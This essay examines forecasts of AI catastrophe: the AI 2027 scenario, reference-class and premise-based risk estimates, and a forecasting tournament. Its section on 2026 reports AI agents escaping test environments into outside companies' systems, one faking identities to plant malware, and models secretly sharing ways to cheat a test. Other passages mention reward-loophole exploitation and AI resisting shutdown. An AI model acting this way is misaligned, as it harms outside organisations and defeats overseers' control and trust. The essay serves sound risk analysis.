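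The AI 2027 team wrote their scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then discarded the finished draft and started again. They drew on trends, war games and expert comments. They said they were aiming for predictive accuracy and offered prizes for the best rival scenarios. Daniel Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021 that ran to 2026. Scott Alexander, his co-author on AI 2027, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who didn't notice the date could have taken the earlier scenario for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed.

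The new scenario, AI 2027, had many more readers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, notes in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that even Vice President JD Vance claims to have read it. Marcus argues that it is convincing because of its storytelling, not its forecasting. With help from a novelist, he identified techniques such as cutting to a worried president just when readers might ask how the next AI system works. He also objects that the scenario gives no probabilities and no serious alternatives. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation* argues more generally that a story isn't evidence, because someone can always write another with a different ending.

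Marcus is right that the probabilities are missing, but his own calculation isn't a good substitute. He supposes that the plot needs eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, and multiplies them to get about 4 in 100 billion. Like other long chains of this kind, the calculation treats related developments as independent, even though AI that speeds up research makes later advances more likely, and it covers only one route to disaster. He also wrongly expected AI research agents to remain at the demonstration stage for years.

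Other critics examined the forecasting models that the team published alongside the story. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), the most detailed of these critiques, objected among other things that the models assumed progress would accelerate in a particular way, with hardly any data to support it. Eli Lifland, a forecaster and AI 2027 co-author, accepted several corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He replied that no model of this subject could rely on data alone, and that AI systems better than any human programmer by 2027 were still a serious possibility.

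The title of "AI 2027" also led many readers to think that Kokotajlo and colleagues expected human-level AI in 2027. In November 2025, they added a note explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year, but that their median dates were later. They had to choose one date for the story, whereas they could have shown the whole range in a forecast.

### How the scenario has held up

AI Futures Project mainly defends its scenario by arguing that detailed claims about the future can be checked, unlike vague ones, and it has graded its own repeatedly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. The group also acknowledged an error in a graph it had shared. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90%. Todd (2026), in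 *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period, though he relies partly on the group's own grades.

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a standard coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
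| China merges its AI projects | mid-2026 | no sign of it by August 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

The authors' expectations have changed more than the grades have. FutureSearch (2026), a company that contributed to the original forecasts, says that several authors moved their dates later during 2025. Two of them moved their dates earlier again in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

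The biggest change came in November 2026, when METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

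On this measure, the story did better than the model its authors built later. The measure is uncertain, though, because METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that some of the acceleration probably came from more computing power for experiments. He also points out that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon match top experts in every field, because a lack of data from outside AI research could hold AI back.

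The accurate predictions are good evidence that the scenario's authors understand how AI companies work, but much weaker evidence for how the scenario ends. Its two endings share the same opening, so everything it got right about 2025 and 2026 is equally probable under both (a likelihood ratio of 1). A story in which AI automates coding and then stalls would also fit most of the table.

### Reading scenarios safely

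Before reading a scenario, people should write down a probability for the general event, such as an AI catastrophe by 2040. If their estimate rises from 5% to 15% after reading, they can ask what changed their mind. A fact they can check or a route to disaster they had overlooked is a good reason to raise an estimate. If they can't name anything like that, the increase probably came from the storytelling, and they should go back to 5%.

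It also helps to write several stories that can't all be true. In one, AI takes over AI research in 2027 and progress speeds up dramatically. In another, AI automates coding, but a shortage of data holds AI back for a decade. In a third, governments agree to a long pause before either happens. Someone who reads them on separate days might judge them 40%, 50% and 30% likely. Those estimates add up to 120%, even before allowing for futures nobody has written about, so at least one must come down.

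Two stories that end in the same kind of catastrophe can also inflate the total, just as splitting one branch of a fault tree into two made people think that branch was more important. Readers can compare the total with the figure they wrote down before reading.

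## Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe

Anyone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe before reading a scenario needs some basis for the estimate. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (May 2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to find one in reference classes. He collected past frequencies that might bear on how likely superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) is to kill everyone and what share of humanity's resources it would end up controlling. He called the work rough and meant the results as a starting point.

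His main figures cover the first fifty years after superhuman AI appears. He presents them as risks up to 2070, which is right only if superhuman AI appears almost immediately. If it doesn't appear until 2040, the same figures probably overstate the risk up to 2070.

### A more capable species arrives

People who worry about AI often point to what humans have done to other animals. Between about 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, as people spread around the world, half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) and 67% of genera died out. If AI affects us the way we affected those animals, the risk of catastrophe is very high.

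Those figures treat humans as the only newly intelligent species, but Freitas-Groff also tried wider classes. There are eight species of great ape, and as far as he knows the other seven have never driven another species extinct, so the average for a great ape is 6%. Averaged over about 450 species of primate, it is 0.1%. Among mammals that people introduced to islands, each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and new plant-eaters didn't raise it. Estimates from the whole class therefore range from 0 to 67%.

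Most of that range comes from whether we count the other apes. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) gives a reason to count them, which is that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can choose how they build AI. But someone who fears AI because it would be the most capable thing on Earth has a reason to look only at humans, the one species that has held that position.

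The main weakness of this reference class is its small effective sample size. Hundreds of species died out, but all of them after encountering the same species, humans, so they are close to a single observation. Most were also large animals that bred slowly, whereas people are numerous and live almost everywhere.

Comparing regions within the human case is more useful. The Americas and Australia, where people arrived suddenly, lost 62 to 80% of their megafauna. Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer, lost 11 to 26%. Freitas-Groff sees this as a historical analogy for the worry that AI might become superhuman too quickly for anyone to adapt.

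### Inventions that once looked dangerous

AI is more obviously an invention than a species, and no invention has wiped out humanity. Because there are no extinctions to count, Freitas-Groff used a Jeffreys prior, which gives an extinction probability of $1/(2+2n)$ for the next threatening invention after $n$ without an extinction. The result depends on what counts as a threatening invention, and he counted in three ways. The numbers of inventions in the table are derived from his formula. The last column shows the extinction rate per invention at which there would have been only a 1% chance of seeing that many inventions without an extinction.

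| What he counted | Inventions | Estimate | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each invention for which he could think of an extinction story | about 81 | 0.6% | 6% |
| Distinct categories of such inventions | 9 | 5% | 40% |
| Past inventions, if they seemed threatening as often as emerging ones do now | about 7 | 6% | 49% |

The difference between 0.6% and 6% is not very informative. The Jeffreys prior gives the first threatening invention an even chance of ending humanity, which is absurd, and a short list of inventions only partly corrects this. Freitas-Groff regards these estimates as something like an upper bound. Davidson's method, with a first-trial probability of 1 in 100 and one virtual success, gives 0.9% for seven inventions and 0.6% for 81. The number of inventions then hardly matters, but only because the assumed 1 in 100 largely determines the result.

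The record is also unfinished. Nuclear weapons and genetic engineering count as inventions that didn't cause extinction, but both are still with us.

### Known threats and false alarms

A third class consists of other things that could supposedly kill everyone, where scientists have some data on how likely that is. It includes asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks. The estimated probabilities over fifty years range from zero to 0.056%, and the highest comes from extending Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power law for terrorism to 8 billion deaths.

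The argument for using this class is that killing everyone is very hard, whatever the cause. But the class leaves out threats that can't be estimated from data, so it overrepresents natural dangers, which 200,000 years of human survival have shown to be small. It also contains few dangers that can respond to what people do. Nuclear contamination, Carlsmith's example, is hard to clean up but doesn't react to the cleanup, whereas a capable AI system with the wrong goals might actively resist efforts to stop it. Freitas-Groff agrees that this makes the figures too low as a guide to AI.

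Skeptics often prefer a much broader reference class, such as all predictions of doom. Hadshar (2023) interviewed six researchers who work on the subject for *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. One of them said that a version of this argument is the best objection he hears from very smart people. They tell him that if they accepted arguments like his, they would also have to believe a lot of other people who say crazy-sounding things.

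Every prediction of human extinction whose date has passed was wrong. Under the Jeffreys prior, a list of 100 such predictions would give a probability of 0.5% that the next one is right, and a list of 1,000 would give 0.05%. Anyone can therefore lower the estimate by adding the predictions of street preachers, which have no bearing on AI. A narrower class would include only dangers that many specialists still took seriously after studying them. AI would qualify, because hundreds of experts signed a statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The class would exclude the comet scare of 1910, which most astronomers thought ridiculous. This narrower class is more relevant, but it has few members and some of their outcomes are still unknown.

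Some predictions also fail because people act on them. Carlsmith says that in 1950 he would have expected far more countries to have nuclear weapons by 2021 than did. If treaties and diplomacy limited their spread, the pessimists were right about the danger even though their prediction failed.

Carlsmith still takes the general objection seriously. He suspects that detailed visions of the future like his own usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He also notes that he talks about AI mostly with friends and colleagues, who are heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to allow for both problems when choosing his probabilities, but admits this is difficult.

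### Powerful organizations, and why control scores higher than extinction

Governments and companies combine many human minds, so they are arguably superhuman already. They haven't driven ordinary people extinct, but they have taken control of a large share of resources. By one measure, corporations hold 54% of the world's assets, and government spending in the United States was about 44% of the economy. Freitas-Groff used this reference class only for his second question, the share of resources that AI might control, and got an average of 20%.

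The analogy between organizations and AI is weak because people own and staff organizations, and can quit. Carlsmith argues that human abilities limit corporations, and human values guide them, in ways that would not apply to fully automated corporations.

Across all his reference classes, Freitas-Groff estimated that AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to people, with averages of 16 to 26%. This surprised him because his averages for extinction were no higher than about 4%. One reason for the difference is that history contains many takeovers and transformations but no human extinctions. People, for example, now use about half of the world's habitable land. Of the inventions that might have transformed the world, about 18% did. Extending existing trends in automation gives machines between a third and two-thirds of the economy.

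The two quantities also measure different things. The figure for control is a share, so 20% could mean that AI will certainly run a fifth of the economy or that there is a one in five chance it will run everything. It also includes harmless cases, such as a factory full of robots that do exactly what their owners want. So 16 to 26% is not the probability of a hostile takeover. Freitas-Groff suggests that existential risk lies between his figures for extinction and for control, because people could survive and still permanently lose their say over the future.

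### What the classes add up to

The last two reference classes in the extinction estimate are product defects, such as car recalls and drugs withdrawn for safety reasons, and harmful incidents involving AI. Freitas-Groff didn't find product defects very informative. When he looked in 2023, AI had killed people in at most a few dozen incidents, and probably fewer than ten. He fitted several curves to the death tolls and extended them to 8 billion deaths to estimate the annual chance of extinction. The bell curves gave zero, and the power laws gave up to 1 in 10,000. None of the curves passed a test of fit, and he advised readers to treat the results with great skepticism.

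| Reference class | Range over fifty years | Average |
|---|---|---|
| More capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Product defects | almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% |
| AI incidents up to 2023 | 0 to 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

(For AI incidents, his summary gives 0.1% as the maximum, but that appears to be the figure for ten years.)

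Freitas-Groff says the probability of extinction by 2070 is anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. His weighted ordinary average is about 4%, and his geometric average is 0.03%, more than a hundred times lower. The ordinary average is usually the better choice for reference classes, but this one depends heavily on the mammoths, whose 67% figure adds more than three percentage points even with a weight of 5%.

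Freitas-Groff expects critics to call this reference class tennis, and he concedes that there are many classes to choose from. He replies that the exercise at least shows which class someone needs to defend a given number. Only the human effect on megafauna implies a risk of extinction above 50% from a comparable cause. Anyone who puts the risk at 90%, or at one in a billion, needs an argument from outside these classes.

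### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith had already tried the other main approach, dividing the event into steps. He considered only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. For each premise in the table, he estimated the probability that it would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or hacking, makes plans, and understands what power would let it do | 65% |
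| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways than to build a version that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
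| All six | 5% |

The two 40% figures lower the total the most. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to make AI that would never seek power, but he was much less sure that it would be hard to make AI that wouldn't seek power in the situations it would actually encounter. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. He also saw a big gap between a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the end of human control.

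Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. When he put in low and high guesses for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to over 10%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by only a seventh, so that 65% becomes 74% and 40% becomes 46%, roughly doubles the product of all six.

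Multiplying the probabilities in a long chain of premises like this tends to give a total that is too low. Aware of this, Carlsmith redid the estimate with three premises and got 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. He also notes that his total excludes catastrophes that don't satisfy all six, for which he would add a percentage point or two.

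Splitting the estimate into steps lets people see where they disagree. For example, AI has advanced much faster since 2021 than most people expected, which mainly affects the first two premises. Even if both were certain, the total would only rise to 10%. Anyone who gives a much higher figure must also think that AI will be harder to control than Carlsmith did in 2021, or that people will be worse at containing the damage. Faster progress could affect those judgments too, since he thought it would leave less time to learn from failures.

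Carlsmith's original 5% is close to Freitas-Groff's ordinary average of 4%, but the similarity is weak evidence for either estimate, because Carlsmith's figure includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered, and allows for a 35% chance that nobody builds the relevant AI in time.

### The case against using these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all such estimates. Their argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes roughly as follows:

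1. A government that restricts people's freedom has to justify doing so, and it can't rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar cases, by deriving it from a theory, or by pointing to a record of good judgment.
3. There are no similar cases. Animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents reveal nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
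4. There is no theory. Asteroids obey known physics, but the future of AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern it.
5. That leaves judgment, and nobody can measure a forecaster's skill on events this rare.
6. The estimates are therefore guesses, or "feelings dressed up as numbers", and they can't justify costly policies such as restricting AI development.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of a rule against releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. The rule would hurt companies and researchers who benefit from such models, and they could fairly ask where the probability of catastrophe came from. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to governments acting on these forecasts, not to academics or companies making them.

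The third premise is too strong, and they partly concede this by calling the lack of a reference class a matter of degree. Insurers' estimates for car accidents might vary by 20% with the choice of past data. Estimates for a Greek exit from the euro would vary more, and estimates for human extinction from AI more still. But if the lack is a matter of degree, the available reference classes still provide a little evidence. The fate of the megafauna, for example, seems at least slightly relevant to what happens when something more capable arrives.

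The rest of the premise is harder to answer. Freitas-Groff's reference classes mostly concern what happens once superhuman AI exists, but none of them contains a case of people trying to control something more intelligent than themselves, which is the main point of disagreement.

### Deciding without a good number

The usual reply is that governments can't avoid relying on a probability, even if they never write it down. Carlsmith similarly says that our actions often express "bets" about the future whether or not we make a forecast. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI catastrophe would cause $1,000 trillion of harm, and a government is considering three precautions.

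| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth it if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report incidents | $100 million | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long safety tests before each release | $1 trillion | 10% | 1% |
| A worldwide ban on advanced AI | $200 trillion | 50% | 40% |

A government that rejects the safety tests because of their cost is acting as if the risk were below 1%, even if it refuses to discuss probabilities.

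The table also shows that even a very wide range of estimates can be enough to decide on some policies. If the risk is anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, the reporting rule is worth its cost and the ban isn't. Only the decision on safety tests depends on a better estimate. This is close to the approach of Narayanan and Kapoor, who recommend policies that make sense across a range of possible risks. They would also want the policies to help even if the risk is negligible, and the reporting rule would have to pass that stricter test through its other benefits.

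They can also reply that the legitimacy of a restriction doesn't depend on its costs and benefits. If the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict others, a guess of 5% doesn't meet it, even when a cost-benefit analysis favors the restriction. That is a reasonable principle for governments, but failing to meet the burden of proof doesn't show that the risk is small, just as an acquittal in a criminal court doesn't show that the defendant is innocent.

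People sometimes treat an unprecedented danger as an unlikely one. Novelty is a reason for a wide range, but it doesn't push the range toward zero. It doesn't push it toward 50% either, since far more novel disasters are conceivable than could all be likely. One reader made a similar point in a comment on the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, and the reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had also mocked an American official for calling herself an optimist with an estimate of 15%. They said this was about a thousand times too high for that label, which implies a cut-off of around 0.015%.

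Another comment argues that both sides lack a baseline for AI risk. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody intervenes, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI companies, however, try to make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of making them useful, so a single "probability of AI catastrophe" includes a guess about everything people will do to prevent it. To judge a precaution, a policymaker needs estimates of the risk with and without it. In the table, the difference appears as the share of the risk each precaution removes, and those shares are at least as hard to justify as the risk estimate itself.

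### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI belongs in the reference class of "normal technology", alongside electricity and the internet. Such technologies take decades to change the world because organizations adopt them much more slowly than engineers invent them. Factories took about forty years to reorganize around electric motors. If AI follows the same pattern, people will have time to notice and fix failures, and AI will remain a tool.

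Placing AI in a reference class with technologies as general as electricity barely lowers the estimate. If there have been ten such technologies and none caused an extinction, the Jeffreys prior gives 1/22, or 4.5%, for the next one, compared with Carlsmith's original 5%. A low estimate has to rest on the causal argument that slow adoption allows time for correction.

Carlsmith accepts part of that argument. He expects failures to lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, just as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. But he thinks these corrections could fail if AI takes over the work of improving AI. METR's finding that AI had sharply accelerated progress at Anthropic is evidence that AI development, at least, no longer follows the pattern of electricity. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly hospitals, banks and armies will hand decisions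 to AI.

The comparison with electricity also assumes that AI won't act against its users' wishes. Electricity can start a fire, but it can't try to get around safeguards as an AI might. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are beginning to provide some evidence on whether AI does this.

### What the escapes of 2026 change

When Hadshar reviewed the evidence in October 2023, she found many cases of AI systems exploiting loopholes in their goals. In one, a program meant to win a boat race went around in circles, crashing repeatedly, because it scored points for hitting targets along the way. But there were no public examples of AI systems seeking power because their goals conflicted with people's. She concluded that it was hard to be very confident either that the risk was large or that there was none.

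On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organizations. In August, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed more cases on the same day. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent had faked identities to plant malware.

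The AI class had no incidents like these in 2023, but they don't provide a usable rate. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later search that found four cases, or about 1 in 120 million. The rates differ about 5,000-fold, probably because most transcripts in the larger search gave a model little opportunity to get out.

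The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic's earliest cases dated from April, but the company found them only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. The two affected organizations it reached hadn't noticed anything. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff failed for weeks to notice that a group of models had set up a secret message board to share ways of cheating on a test. There were probably more escapes than anyone has reported, and some of the apparent surge in 2026 comes from companies starting to search. All four cases in the larger search happened in tests built by the same outside contractor, so they are closer to one failure than to four independent ones.

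It is debatable whether these incidents belong in the same class as a catastrophe. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a mistake in the setup. The company considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic is judging its own product here, though it has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The setup is harder to blame for what happened at OpenAI, where the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

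The Claude models also responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognized that they were real and carried on. Another suspected it was on the real internet but then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Three cases are far too few to establish a trend, as Anthropic acknowledges. But if newer models do stop more reliably, extrapolating from the number of incidents would overstate the risk from later models.

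Freitas-Groff fitted his curves to deaths, and nobody is known to have died in these incidents, so they would not change his curves. As with nuclear near misses, simply adding incidents to the list barely changes the estimated risk of a catastrophe. But the incidents are evidence against treating AI as just another tool, because agents got around barriers and harmed outsiders while working on their assigned tasks, which no earlier general-purpose technology could do.

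Carlsmith's estimate depends more on how people respond to incidents than on the incidents themselves. He expected many "warning shots" before any trillion-dollar disaster, both in futures where people fix the problem and in futures where they don't. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that some observers used the same phrase for the Hugging Face break-in. If warning shots come early in both kinds of future, the break-in is poor evidence of which one we are in.

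Escapes that continue after companies have tightened their tests would be better evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of another serious escape within two years is 80% if AI is heading for a catastrophe and 40% if it isn't. Someone who starts with a 5% estimate of catastrophe should raise it to about 10% if there is another escape, and lower it to about 2% if there isn't and companies have kept looking.

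## What forecasters have said about AI risk, and how accurate they have been

Carlsmith and Freitas-Groff each estimated the risk from AI largely on their own. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute paid people who disagreed about that risk to argue with each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also produced the pandemic forecasts, ran from June to October with 169 participants. In the first of four stages they made forecasts alone, and they then revised them in teams, which wrote up the main arguments on each side. The institute gave prizes to accurate forecasters and to people whose written reasons helped others become more accurate.

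An AI catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of humanity would die within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left. Hadshar gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
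| Extinction by AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction by AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Estimates also varied widely within each group. For extinction by 2100, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more, and another quarter said close to zero. Some superforecasters therefore gave higher estimates than some experts.

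Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42% of all the experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suspected that experts willing to spend months on such a project were unusually open to strange ideas. Still, when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

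### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also guess what the other experts and superforecasters will say, and score higher for better guesses. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposed this method for topics where objective scoring isn't possible. If careful thought brings people closer to the truth, someone trying to guess what careful people will say has a reason to think carefully too.

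The participants who were best at guessing other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk than the rest. Among the top-scoring fifth of each group, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, partly because the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Also, the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at guessing other superforecasters' answers, which may only mean that they are a small community who know each other's views.

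*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. This doesn't mean they were wrong about AI. The method may work less well in similar tournaments in future, because entrants can now copy the published medians.

### Precedent against novelty

Much of the argument was about whether past experience applies to AI. People with low estimates pointed out that forecasts of advanced AI have a poor record. They also argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult to organize, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by going after them. People with high estimates replied that AI could use many means, including pathogens and nuclear weapons, and would need to succeed only once. They added that it might have a reason to act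 first, to stop people from switching it off.

Wars and plagues have always left survivors, but an AI, unlike a war or a plague, could search for them. The argument that people in remote places would survive therefore depends on the claim that an AI wouldn't bother to look.

The superforecasters and experts disagreed mostly about what would happen once AGI existed, and less about when it would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high as the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before.

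### Why so few people changed their minds

Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants had been carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Participants suggested more ordinary reasons. One recalled that their teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and that feedback often took more than a week.

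The institute tried again in the spring of 2023 with a smaller group that discussed only the risk from AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week "adversarial collaboration" between 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to growing attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the skeptics had said.

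Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of their disagreement. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to only 21.5 percentage points.

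Cruxes change estimates so little partly because the possible rises and falls in an estimate have to balance, as they did for the asteroid 2024 YR4. In one of the report's examples, a person starts at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of a finding that would cut their estimate to 6.2%. If that finding doesn't appear, their estimate should rise to 29.7%, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% is 25%. This more likely result changes their estimate by less than five points.

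The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

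Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different starting points. Skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out when humans arrived, so the two groups were using different reference classes. When people start far apart, good evidence doesn't necessarily bring their percentages together. If a skeptic at 0.1% and a concerned person at 25% both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, they end up at about 1% and 77%.

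The organisers chose participants who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about experts in general. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got answers from 111 AI experts. Their views fell into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. About 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

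Unfamiliarity with the arguments doesn't seem to fully explain skepticism about AI risk. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject without becoming much more concerned. If people who have read more are more worried, that may be partly because worried people are more likely to read about it.

### The first results

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes.

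| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' figures made each outcome two to four times as probable as the superforecasters' did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress if the outcomes were independent. But faster progress in language models would make all four more likely, so the results in the table are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

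Experts also expected more progress in green technology than superforecasters did, but there it made their forecasts less accurate. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' forecast was 60 times too high and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

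Individual members of both groups did no better than two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

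The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. Short-term accuracy therefore didn't help show whose long-term forecasts to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. These results don't support dismissing either the worried or the unworried as bad forecasters.

### Precedent when the trend is steep

The no-change rule and the trend rule both rely on precedent, but the first assumes a constant level and the second a constant rate of change. They give nearly the same forecast for quantities that change slowly. If something doubles every six months, a no-change forecast will be too low by a factor of 16 after two years, and a cautious forecast of one doubling a year will still be too low by a factor of four.

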